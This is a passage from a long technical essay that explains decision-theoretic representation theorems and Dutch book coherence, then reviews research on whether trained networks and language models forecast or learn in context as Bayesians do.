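The theorem requires an enormous number of preferences, because it counts every function from states to outcomes as an act. One such act yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, which nobody could perform. Describing outcomes in more detail creates more impossible acts. Lemonade is nicer in hot weather, so the third axiom is plausible only if "lemonade in hot weather" is a separate outcome. But then some act must produce lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

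Jeffrey and Bolker avoid impossible acts by making propositions the objects of both belief and preference. In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online post that favours this approach, the propositions include "I will pick up the pen" as well as "It rains". The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Apart from ordering, the main axioms are averaging, impartiality and continuity. When A and B are incompatible, averaging requires "A or B" to rank no higher than the better of the two and no lower than the worse. Impartiality lets us compare the probabilities of A and B when they rank equally. If "A or C" and "B or C" also rank equally for one proposition C that is incompatible with both and ranks differently from them, they must do so for every such C. Continuity is a technical condition on limits.

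The drawback, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory*, is that preferences in this theory do not determine a single probability function. Suppose rain and dry weather each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities −1 and 1. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 and 1.2 respectively, and dividing the desirabilities by the same numbers, gives rain probability 0.4 and desirability −1.25, and dry weather probability 0.6 and desirability about 0.83. "Rain or dry weather" still has desirability 0. The whole ranking stays the same if every proposition's probability is multiplied by 1 plus a fifth of its desirability, and its desirability is divided by the same factor (provided all desirabilities are above −5). So the preferences don't determine whether the person considers rain as likely as dry weather.

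### Probabilities as prices

De Finetti's theorem uses betting prices and needs no ranking of acts. It treats a person's stated probability for a sentence as the price at which they will buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone assigns probability 0.51 to a sentence and 0.51 to its negation, so they will pay 51 cents for a bet on each. The two bets cost $1.02 together and pay $1 whatever happens. The person is certain to lose 2 cents, and a set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book.

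The Dutch book theorem is that no Dutch book exists against a set of stated probabilities if and only if some probability function agrees with all of them. This condition, called probabilistic coherence, applies to probabilities held at one time and doesn't require anyone to revise them by Bayes' rule.

### What a trained predictor supplies

A language model's last step turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so its forecast of the next word is coherent whatever the weights are. Multiplying the forecasts along a text gives coherent probabilities for whole texts. These outputs therefore satisfy de Finetti's condition even before training.

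The probabilities the model expresses in words can be incoherent. If a user asks for the chance of rain in one prompt and the chance of no rain in another, the model may output 60% and 50%, because nothing in its design forces the two answers to add up to 100%.

The other theorems require preferences, but a language model's outputs are forecasts of the next word. A high probability for "umbrella" doesn't show a preference for umbrellas. A researcher can describe two options in a prompt, label them A and B, and count the model's answer as a choice. But if the model gives A a probability of 0.7, the researcher could record a preference for A, a random choice between nearly equal options, or a forecast of what the author of such a text would write. The data used to apply the theorem depend on which interpretation the researcher chooses.

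*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes a procedure for collecting such data. Each batch of questions gives the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because answers in different roles need not agree. The same problem also appears in several wordings, and conflicting answers count as a violation. These are sensible rules for a test, but if a model has coherent preferences only within each role, any utility function derived from the theorem describes the model only in that role. Anyone using it to predict what the model will do outside the test needs a separate reason to expect the role to last.

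A network trained to act, such as a game-playing network, does make choices, but only among the moves available in the positions it reaches. Savage's theorem requires far more comparisons than these choices provide.

### Different beliefs, the same choices

Even if we could observe every preference that Savage's theorem requires, those preferences would determine a unique probability function only if each outcome has the same value in every state.

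Suppose a walker gives rain a probability of 1/4. A walk without an umbrella has utility 10 if it's dry and 0 if it rains, and a walk with one has utility 6 either way. Leaving the umbrella at home has expected utility 7.5, and taking it has 6. We can describe the same walker differently by multiplying all utilities in the dry state by three and dividing that state's probability by three. Both states then have a weight of 1/4, so after renormalising each has probability 1/2. Leaving the umbrella now has expected utility 1/2 × 30 = 15, and taking it has 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 18 = 12. The change doubles the expected utility of every act, so a walker who thinks rain unlikely always makes the same choices as one who thinks rain as likely as not but cares three times as much about what happens on dry days.

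The walker's response to evidence doesn't help us tell the two descriptions apart. Suppose dark clouds are three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. When the walker sees dark clouds, the probability of rain rises from 1/4 to 1/2 under the first description and from 1/2 to 3/4 under the second. The expected utilities are then 5 without the umbrella and 6 with it under the first description, and 7.5 and 9 under the second, so the walker takes the umbrella under both.

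Savage's third axiom doesn't exclude the second description, because it requires only that outcomes have the same order in every state, and tripling the utilities preserves that order. Edi Karni argues in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that the assumption of equal utility across states has no behavioural content. Infinitely many priors fit the same preferences, so a person's choices can't show whether Savage's prior is the one they really have.

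The problem matters most when we want to infer a system's goals from its behavior. If the system avoids a risky option, it may assign a low probability to success, or it may give little weight to outcomes in the states where the option would succeed.

### Is the representation true of anything?

Even a unique representation might not describe what goes on inside the agent. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that representing a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. The theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which would no longer match his actual beliefs and desires. The philosopher Alan Hájek makes a similar point.

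Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that the form of the representation is also a choice. Suppose an agent's preferences maximise expected utility with probabilities p. We could instead describe the agent's beliefs with b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. These numbers break the axioms of probability, because the values for an event and its negation add up to 11, while a certain event has only 10. But they yield the same preferences if the agent maximises the sum of (b × utility − utility) over the possible outcomes. The theorem gives no reason to credit the agent with p and expected utility rather than b and this other rule.

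Hájek answers that the view that beliefs should be probabilities means they should satisfy the standard axioms, and b doesn't. Edward Elliott finds this unconvincing in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Axioms apply to numbers, and a belief isn't a number, so two scales could describe the same belief accurately, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Elliott counts Zynda's scale as another way of writing down the same beliefs, but he does not say the same of the rescaling behind the umbrella example, which can reverse which of two events the agent considers more probable.

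Constructivists go further and count all these descriptions as equivalent. They take preferences as basic and treat a probability as just a way to summarise the pattern in them. On this view, an agent's beliefs are the probabilities in the best representation of its preferences, so there is no hidden fact about its beliefs that the representation could get wrong. "The network has beliefs" would then be a fairly modest claim that researchers could check from behaviour alone.

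Meacham and Weisberg reply that this makes the terms precise but uninteresting. Some people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We can always fit this behaviour with a utility function that includes the pleasure of a bargain. But if utility includes every habit and impulse, "maximise utility" is no longer advice and explains very little. They also reject the weaker claim that people approximately maximise expected utility. An approximation is informative only if no equally simple theory does better, and they argue that psychologists have several that do. This is also a good standard for the claim that a network is approximately Bayesian.

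Constructivism is hard to reconcile with how alignment arguments use these theorems. Those arguments use a system's utility function to predict what it will do in situations nobody has observed. A utility function that only summarises past choices is no more reliable for such predictions than the as-if description of a network that has memorised Laplace's rule.

### Versions for finite data

Savage's theorem covers infinitely many comparisons, but a researcher can ask only finitely many questions. Andrews collects three theorems that work with finite data and turns each into a score that a computer can calculate from a model's answers. None of the scores requires knowing the right answers.

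For de Finetti's theorem, the score is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee when the absolute values of the stakes add up to at most 1. Finding the best stakes is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. If the model assigns probability 0.51 to a sentence and 0.51 to its negation, the bettor's best strategy is to sell the model half a unit of each bet, for a guaranteed profit of 0.01. Coherent probabilities have a score of zero.

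Sydney Afriat proved that a shopper's choices satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference if and only if some continuous utility function that increases with every good explains them all. For example, suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper with £10 buys two apples and four pears. Later the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends £10 on four apples and two pears. Each basket would have cost only £8 when the shopper bought the other, so the shopper preferred each basket to the other even when the other left £2 to spare. The axiom forbids this pair of choices, and it also forbids longer cycles of the same kind.

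The usual way to measure a violation is to shrink the shopper's budgets in the comparisons until the contradiction disappears. Here it disappears at 80% of the original budgets, so the index is 0.8. An index of 1 normally indicates full consistency, but Andrews warns that the index can equal 1 despite a violation if another basket costs exactly the whole budget. He proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this.

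Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's theorem tests beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a model can buy rain tickets, which pay £1 if it rains, and dry tickets, which pay £1 if it stays dry. In round one, rain tickets cost 60p and dry tickets 40p, and the model spends £10 on 12 rain tickets and 7 dry ones. In round two the prices are reversed, and it spends £30 on 24 rain tickets and 34 dry ones. These purchases pass Afriat's test, because the second bundle would have cost £28 in round one, when the model had only £10.

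These purchases violate Echenique and Saito's axiom. If the buyer's utility function is concave, an extra pound is worth no more to them when they already have more money. So a buyer who ends up with more money in the rain than in dry weather, even though rain tickets cost one and a half times as much, must consider rain at least one and a half times as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, the buyer in the second round must consider dry weather at least one and a half times as likely as rain, and no single prior fits both rounds. The axiom rules out every contradiction of this kind, however many rounds and states it involves, and it holds if and only if some prior and some concave utility function explain all the purchases.

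Andrews measures the violation by ignoring comparisons between similar payoffs. In this example, the contradiction disappears once the test ignores the difference between 24 and 34, so the score is 24/34, or about 0.71 out of 1. He knew of no published test of this kind on language models.

Because the theorems work in both directions, a model that passes has met every requirement that the given standard places on those answers. But many utility functions will usually fit the same finite data, and they may predict different answers to the next question. Andrews also stresses that a coherent objective can still be bad. A model could satisfy every axiom of subjective expected utility with an absurd prior and a terrible utility function. He therefore recommends using the scores alongside other ways of evaluating and training models.

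### When a way of learning can be relabelled as Bayesian

The theorems so far concern choices or probabilities at one time. Chauvin (2021), in *Euclidean Properties of Bayesian Updating*, proves a theorem about learning. A learning rule here is a set of possible beliefs and a set of functions for how each piece of evidence changes them. The beliefs can be anything, including sentences. The rule is a "Virtual Bayesian" if we can relabel each belief as a different probability distribution so that every change follows Bayes' rule.

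One of Chauvin's examples is a woman who describes the risk that her house will flood. At first she thinks "the risk is small". After a month of heavy rain she thinks "there's some risk", and after half a year with little rain she goes back to "the risk is small". When a downpour almost floods the house, she thinks "the risk is real". If we relabel the three statements as probabilities of 1%, 3% and 8%, her opinions change as a Bayesian's would, although she never thinks about probabilities. The month of heavy rain moves her from 1% to 3% if such rain is about three times as likely when a flood is coming as when it isn't, and suitable likelihoods for the dry half-year and the downpour give the other changes.

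A man calls the same risk "high" after a month with rain and "low" after a month without. No relabelling of his beliefs can make him Bayesian, because if one rainy month raised his probability of some hypothesis, a second would have to raise it again, but his belief stays the same after the second.

Chauvin's theorem has three main axioms:

- Injectivity: the same evidence never takes two different beliefs to the same new belief.
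- Commutativity: the order of the evidence doesn't matter.
- Acyclicity: receiving the same evidence several times never has the same effect as receiving it once.

The man violates all three, since his belief depends only on the latest month. The other three conditions are technical. The beliefs and the pieces of evidence must be countably infinite in number, exactly one piece of evidence must lead from some starting belief to each belief, and evidence must be able to move beliefs in more than one direction. A learning rule is a Virtual Bayesian if and only if it meets all six conditions.

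To prove this, Chauvin adds an inverse and fractions for every piece of evidence, so that evidence can be added, subtracted and scaled like vectors. He then assigns each piece a real number, positive for some and negative for others, so that the number for combined evidence is the sum of the numbers for its parts. Bayes' rule also becomes addition when written in log odds, so these numbers can serve as log likelihood ratios between two hypotheses. The hypotheses need not correspond to anything the learner is learning about. A list of pros and cons qualifies as a Virtual Bayesian, and so does a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running total of the rewards from each action and makes no predictions.

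The axioms are simple, but they exclude a basic form of gradient descent. Consider a network with a single weight w that tries to match each number x it sees, with loss (w − x)²/2. A training step of fixed size α replaces w with (1 − α)w + αx, a weighted average of the old weight and the new number. Chauvin shows that averaging with fixed weights violates commutativity. For example, if w starts at 0.5 and α is 1/2, seeing 0 and then 1 leaves w at 0.625, while seeing 1 and then 0 leaves it at 0.375. The rule becomes a Virtual Bayesian if the learner also keeps count of the evidence and gives each new item less weight as the count grows, as an ordinary running average does. Developers often shrink the step size during training, but in a deep network each step depends on the current weights in a more complicated way, so shrinking the steps doesn't generally make the order of the examples irrelevant.

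## Networks trained on tasks drawn from a known prior

A trained network may make Bayesian forecasts even if training doesn't update its weights as a Bayesian would. Li and Teng showed that the forecaster with the lowest average log loss uses the posterior predictive, with the training distribution over tasks as its prior. If researchers choose that distribution themselves, they know the prior and can measure the gap between the network's forecasts and the Bayesian ones.

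### Average loss as prior-weighted risk

Suppose half the coins in a bag are fair and the other half have two heads. For each training sequence, a program picks a coin at random and tosses it twice. The network receives the first toss and is trained with squared error to forecast the probability that the second is heads. On average, four of every eight sequences come from two-headed coins and are all heads-heads. The other four come from fair coins, one each of heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. The second toss is therefore heads in five of the six sequences that start with heads and in one of the two that start with tails, so the forecasts with the lowest average loss are 5/6 after heads and 1/2 after tails.

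Bayes' rule gives the same answers. Seeing one head raises the probability that the coin is two-headed from 1/2 to 2/3, so the posterior predictive probability of heads on the next flip is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Training the network doesn't require describing the two kinds of coin to it or applying Bayes' rule.

The same reasoning covers other tasks and losses. The average training loss is the network's average risk across tasks, weighted by how often the program picks each one, and a rule that minimises such an average is Bayes-optimal. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that the result for log loss applies to every architecture but leaves open whether a particular network can represent or learn the best forecaster.

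The researchers who trained these networks wrote the prior into a program and chose the loss themselves, which gives the Bayesian description a firmer basis than the theorems do. Observers of the two-coin guesser could recover only a range of priors, and observers of the walker with the umbrella couldn't separate beliefs from utilities.

We can also see where the loss comes from. A network that ignores the first toss and always forecasts 3/4 has an average loss of 3/16, which splits into three parts:

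3/16 = 1/8 + 1/24 + 1/48

The 1/8 comes from the randomness of the fair coins and would remain even if the network knew which coin it had. The 1/24 comes from uncertainty about which coin it is after one toss. These add up to 1/6, the loss of the Bayes-optimal forecaster. The remaining 1/48 is the Bayes gap, the only part that better training could remove.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use the same split for regression tasks, in which a network receives pairs of inputs and outputs and must estimate the output for a new input. They measure the error against the true function, without the noise in the outputs, so only two terms remain:

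risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The posterior variance measures how much the answer varies across the functions that are still plausible. More examples in the prompt reduce it on average, but more training doesn't. This identity holds for any forecaster, and Wakayama and Suzuki note that it extends to a broad class of other losses.

### How much training closes the gap

Wakayama and Suzuki then bound the Bayes gap of a network trained on N prompts of p examples each. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the expected gap is at most of order

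m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

Here m is the number of features the network computes from each example, and d is each example's dimension, counting inputs and output. The exponent α, which is at most 1, describes how smoothly the Bayesian forecast varies with the examples. Extra features allow a closer approximation to that forecast but take more data to fit. With the best choice of m, the first two terms shrink in proportion to (pN)^(−2α/(d+2α)). If α is 1 and d is 2, a hundred times as much data makes these terms ten times smaller. If d is 20, the same increase reduces them by only about a third. The last term depends on N alone, because longer prompts can't make up for too few tasks.

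The bound applies to a simplified transformer. Wakayama and Suzuki assume uniform attention, which gives every example the same weight, whereas ordinary attention averages information from earlier items with weights that depend on their content. Their network computes features for each example, averages them, and passes the average and the new input to a second network. This ignores the order of the examples, which doesn't matter when they are exchangeable. Extending the proof to ordinary attention is difficult because the weights depend on the whole prompt.

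Wakayama and Suzuki also trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks. A formula with terms in pN and N explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, while formulas using only N or only p explained 3% or less. After about three examples, the error of a well-trained network was close to that of a Bayesian who already knew which kind of task it was. They take these results as support for the general trend and don't claim that the exponents in the bound are accurate.

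The last theorem covers the case where the inputs change between training and use but the mixture of tasks stays the same. It limits the change in the Bayes gap to a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the old and new prompts, which is roughly the average distance the old prompts would have to move to become the new ones. The multiple depends on how sharply the network and the Bayesian forecast respond to small changes in the prompt, so it can be large for a very sensitive network, in which case the theorem guarantees little.

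### Networks built to imitate a prior

Engineers use the argument about average loss to build forecasters. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes prior-fitted networks, which are trained entirely on synthetic data. An engineer defines the prior by writing a program that generates random datasets. During training, the network receives part of a dataset and predicts a held-out item. After training, a user supplies a real dataset as input, and the network outputs an approximate posterior predictive distribution with its weights unchanged.

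Standard Bayesian methods usually need to calculate how probable the data are under each hypothesis. A prior-fitted network needs only samples from the prior, so the prior can be much more complicated. TabPFN, the best-known example, predicts one column of a table from the others after training on tables generated from random causal graphs. Müller and colleagues report that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in five seconds than any competing method did with four hours of tuning.

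Müller and colleagues think the most important open question is which properties of true Bayesian forecasts these networks keep. In a small experiment on the martingale property, they drew outcomes from a network's forecasts, added them to its data and repeated the process. The standard deviation of the forecasts shrank slightly over the first few steps, which violates the property, and then stayed level. The section on networks that perform well without Bayesian updating covers TabPFN's larger failures of predictive coherence. Müller and colleagues also warn that a network can approximate the Bayesian forecast badly even on datasets that its prior allows, and that nobody yet understands when this happens. Sometimes the networks do well on datasets outside their prior, where a Bayesian would settle on the nearest wrong hypothesis.

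A transformer with no information about positions gives the same forecast after one head as after ten in a row, because attention weights add up to 1 and an average of identical items is the same however many there are. Laplace's rule forecasts 2/3 after one head and 11/12 after ten. Müller and colleagues trained the original prior-fitted architecture on coin tosses, and it failed in this way. A uniform-attention network like Wakayama and Suzuki's would fail too. More training can't close this part of the Bayes gap, because no setting of the network's parameters gives the right forecasts. The second version of TabPFN avoids the problem by adding random noise as extra columns, which makes identical rows distinguishable.

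### Comparing networks with the exact posterior

Agarwal and colleagues tested how close training comes to the minimum loss on tasks with a known posterior. In one task, each sequence is built from a new random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs and shows one pair at a time. A Bayesian gives equal probability to every output that hasn't appeared yet. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, so a network can't memorise them. The researchers compared the entropy of each network's forecasts, a measure of their uncertainty, with the entropy of the exact Bayesian forecasts. A transformer with 2.67 million weights was off by 0.003 bits on average. A plain feedforward network of the same size, which received the whole sequence at once, was off by 1.85 bits.

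Another task uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step with probabilities that depend on the state. A Bayesian keeps a probability for each of the five hidden states and updates all of them after every symbol. A transformer matched the exact entropy to within 0.0001 bits on sequences of the training length. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, did well on the pairings but differed from the exact entropy by 0.41 bits here. Two forecasts can have the same entropy and still differ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures this difference, was below 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) between the transformers' forecasts and the exact ones, both on new inputs in the pairing task and on the hidden Markov models.

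Xie (2025), in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network trained on classification?*, found that a network closely approximated the posterior in a simple classification task, but that a few changes to the task made this much harder. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, give a more detailed example of small changes to a task making a large difference.

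In one experiment, a hidden rule pairs 16 inputs with 16 outputs. Half the time the rule is a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps round after 15. Otherwise it is a random pairing. After two pairs that fit the same rotation, the odds are 15 to 1 that the rule is a rotation, and a third raises them to 210 to 1, because random pairings rarely look like rotations. A small transformer learned to forecast in line with these odds, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. A network with 152 million weights had an error of 0.005 bits.

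The researchers then relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence and put a key to the new labels at the start. The key contains all the information a Bayesian needs, so the best achievable loss is unchanged. The small transformer now missed that loss by 1.28 bits, and one with 112 times as many weights still missed it by 1.17. It had learned to rule out outputs that had already appeared, but it never detected rotations. When a network only had to read the key, it reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 training steps. When it had to read the key and then add, it reached 18.6% after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

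For a medium-sized network, the error on relabelled symbols stayed flat from step 10,000 to step 500,000. So a developer can't conclude that the network is close to Bayes-optimal just because the loss has stopped falling.

Relabelling did no harm when the structure required no arithmetic. In one variant, the special rules swap symbols in pairs: if A goes to B, B goes to A. A network can detect this just by matching the current input with an earlier output. Even with new labels in every sequence, the small transformer was within 0.009 bits of the Bayesian entropy.

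### Few training tasks or many

All these networks were trained on a new task for almost every sequence. If the training data instead reuse a fixed list of tasks, the network might match either of two priors. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this with urns of coloured balls, among other tasks. Before training, they chose random colour proportions for a fixed set of urns. They then drew each training sequence from one of those urns.

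A memorising forecaster uses the list of training urns as its prior, while a generalising forecaster uses the uniform distribution from which the researchers drew the proportions. Suppose the balls come in two colours and there are only two training urns, one with 30% red balls and one with 80%. If a new urn yields 55 red balls in 100 draws, the memorising forecaster gives a probability of about 0.34 that the next ball is red. The generalising forecaster uses Laplace's rule and gives 56/102, or about 0.55.

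Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers trained on a few linear regression tasks behaved like a Bayesian who expects only those tasks. When trained on many tasks, the networks also did well on new ones, and their predictions were close to those of a Bayesian whose prior is the full distribution of tasks.

The argument about average loss supports only the memorising forecaster, which has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. A network that generalises has a positive Bayes gap on that distribution, so some researchers have called such networks non-Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether a network is Bayesian depends on the prior, since the generalising forecaster is Bayes-optimal for the wider distribution. But if researchers can choose the prior after the fact, the Bayesian description loses the advantage it had here over the complete class theorem,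 unless they can predict which prior a network will match.

Wurgaft and colleagues propose a formula for this. They model the network's forecast as a weighted average of the two forecasters, in which the weight on the memorising one is 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

In this formula, N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the memorising forecaster's advantage in average training loss. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising forecasters, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each needs. K_M grows with the number of tasks because the memorising forecaster has to store every urn. The numbers α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to a network's forecasts.

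Early in training, the complexity term favours the simpler forecaster, which is usually the generalising one. The memorising forecaster's advantage in loss counts for more as training goes on, so a network may generalise at first and then shift towards memorising. According to the formula, the time until this shift grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The experimental results mostly matched this prediction, except for the last two observed shifts. Wider networks memorised more. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. They therefore dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that further training in this case only brings a network closer to the generalising forecaster.

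The formula predicted the networks' outputs well across 72 sets of conditions. On average, it explained 97% of the variance in linear regression and agreed with the networks on 92% of classification outputs. It also predicted the behaviour of networks that were not used to fit it, which is better support than a Bayesian description usually gets. However, the researchers supplied both candidate forecasters and tested the formula only on sequences from training tasks. They interpret the weights as posterior probabilities that training assigns to the two forecasters. One can accept the trade-off between loss and complexity without that interpretation, because the formula makes the same predictions whether or not anything in training corresponds to a posterior.

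### Evidence from inside the networks

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, 2020) looked for the Bayesian calculation in the memory of LSTMs. They trained the networks on ten forecasting tasks, such as predicting flips of a biased coin, and on four tasks that involved repeatedly choosing between two levers with unknown payouts. In all fourteen tasks, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayes-optimal solution.

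For a biased coin, a Bayesian needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. To compare this with an LSTM's memory, the researchers trained a separate network to translate one kind of memory state into the other, then checked whether the translated state led to the right output. Translation from the LSTM to the Bayesian worked well, but the reverse sometimes failed, probably because the LSTM stores more than it needs. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give a Bayesian the same counts, but they may leave the LSTM in different states, and the counts alone can't determine which.

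The successful direction, from LSTM states to Bayesian states, is weaker evidence than it seems, because it often worked about as well for untrained networks. A large random network tends to keep a distinct trace of every input history, and a good enough translator can compute the counts from that trace. If the translation succeeds and the two systems already behave alike, the outputs will also match, even if the LSTM never computes any counts.

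Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a more restrictive test. They trained transformers on hidden Markov models and asked whether a linear function of the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input) could recover the probabilities a Bayesian would assign to the hidden states. For one process with three hidden states, the Bayesian's possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. A linear function of 64 activations reproduced this fractal, even on the 80% of inputs that weren't used to fit the function. The pattern emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so the fitting procedure alone doesn't explain it.

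Their other process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the third depends on both. The process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched distances between Bayesian beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-bit forecasts poorly (R² = 0.31). So the transformer represented distinctions that it didn't need for the next forecast but would need for later ones, which fits Nayebi's argument that good performance requires keeping such histories distinct. The linear representation of beliefs is a separate finding, since a transformer built by hand solves this task perfectly without one.

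Shai and colleagues established that the beliefs are present in the activations, but didn't test whether the transformer updates them by Bayes' rule. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied the updating in one-layer transformers in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. A textbook Bayesian revises its previous belief after each symbol in order, whereas attention handles all earlier symbols in parallel. They found that attention adds a separate correction for each symbol, and that the correction shrinks the further back the symbol is. In one of their processes, each further step back multiplied the weight by 0.55.

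Adding corrections gives different results from Bayesian updating. In the two-coin problem, with even prior odds, one head raises the probability of the 0.8 coin from 0.5 to 0.8. Adding the same correction for a second head gives 1.1, while Bayes' rule gives 16/17, or about 0.94. The transformers' activations after attention formed a fractal that differed from the Bayesian one, and the next layer turned it into a close match. The transformers therefore approximated the Bayesian beliefs by a different calculation.

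*Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025) reports a negative result from experiments on feedforward networks. Their input was 100 simulated noisy neurons, in two groups whose reliability varied from trial to trial. The networks had to estimate either a quantity that both groups measured or the sum of two quantities that the groups measured separately. A second network could decode the posterior from the hidden layer, but another could reconstruct most of the original input from the same layer, so the layer was close to a copy of the input. The posterior is a function of the input, so a powerful decoder could compute it from such a copy even if the network under study had not.

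The paper requires a genuine representation of probabilities to discard irrelevant details of the input, be easy to decode, and work under new conditions. The networks did not consistently meet any of these requirements. When trained only on inputs of low reliability and tested on more reliable ones, they did not consistently beat a simple reference method that assumes a fixed amount of uncertainty.

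The training objective may partly explain the difference from the transformer results. Squared error on a single estimate rewards only the posterior mean, whereas next-symbol prediction rewards getting every probability right. The tasks and architectures also differ, so these experiments can't isolate the cause. They show that good performance and a decodable posterior aren't enough to conclude that a network represents probabilities in a useful form.

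### New inputs and unknown goals

The average training loss does not depend on what the network forecasts in contexts that never occur in training. If every coin in the bag had two heads, the training data would contain no tails, and the network could reach the minimum loss whatever it forecast after tails.

Agarwal and colleagues trained two transformers on 20-step sequences from hidden Markov models, one of them without attention in its top two layers. At that length, both were within 0.002 bits of the Bayesian entropy. At 50 steps, the complete transformer was off by 0.03 bits and the other by 1.79, a large error given that the entropy of a forecast over five symbols can't exceed 2.32 bits. Both networks fitted the Bayesian description at the training length, but only the complete transformer had learned something close to a general method.

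The argument also doesn't determine a forecaster's goals, since forecasting an outcome doesn't mean preferring it. For networks trained to earn rewards, such as the lever-pulling LSTMs, the equivalent result is that the best network maximises expected reward over the training tasks. This result depends on the training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that standard training of this kind leads to agents that are indifferent to risk and treat unfamiliar situations as if they knew the probabilities. The paper's modified training methods produced agents sensitive to risk and unfamiliarity.

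Even if we know the training reward, several utility functions may fit the network's choices. If a light comes on with every payout during training, a network that maximises expected payouts makes the same choices as one that maximises how often the light comes on. We could tell them apart only by offering a lever that turns on the light without paying.

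## Whether language models learn from their prompts as Bayesians

The small networks in the known-prior experiments had a prior because researchers wrote one into the program that generated their data. Nobody did this for the text that language models learn from. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suggested in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that ordinary documents also provide a prior, because a document usually keeps to one subject and format.

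### Prompts as evidence about a concept

Short biographies tend to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A model has to pick up this pattern from the first sentences and keep using it to predict such a document well. Xie and colleagues call the pattern a concept. Their mathematical model generates each training document by drawing a concept θ at random from a prior, then producing the words with a hidden Markov model whose transition probabilities depend on θ.

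Suppose a prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". The best forecast of the next word averages over the concepts:

p(word | prompt) = Σ p(word | θ, prompt) × p(θ | prompt)

If the two examples make the name-and-nationality concept much more probable than the others, this average is close to that concept's prediction, and "Polish" gets the highest probability.

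No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is very improbable under the training distribution, and the joins between examples may count as evidence for the wrong concept. Suppose the words inside a typical example favour the right concept by a factor of 8, while a join can favour a rival by at most a factor of 4. Each example then at least doubles the odds on the right concept, and ten examples multiply them by a thousand or more. Xie and colleagues prove that if the evidence inside the examples outweighs the evidence from the joins for every rival, the most probable next word converges to the best answer as the number of examples grows. Longer examples also help, because they add evidence without adding joins.

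The theorem assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in it. To see what real networks do, Xie and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept or had random transitions between tokens. It also failed on prompts from new concepts, as one would expect of a Bayesian whose prior gives those concepts no weight.

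Low training loss did not guarantee good learning from prompts, though. In one setting, an LSTM with a validation loss of 1.35 answered 95.8% of the prompts correctly, while a transformer with a slightly better loss of 1.33 answered 84.7%. Prompts are so unlike the training documents that they hardly affect the average loss, so a low loss gives little assurance that a model's forecasts on prompts are Bayesian. Reordering the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Even an exact Bayesian's answers could depend somewhat on order here, because the hidden state at the end of one example affects the start of the next.

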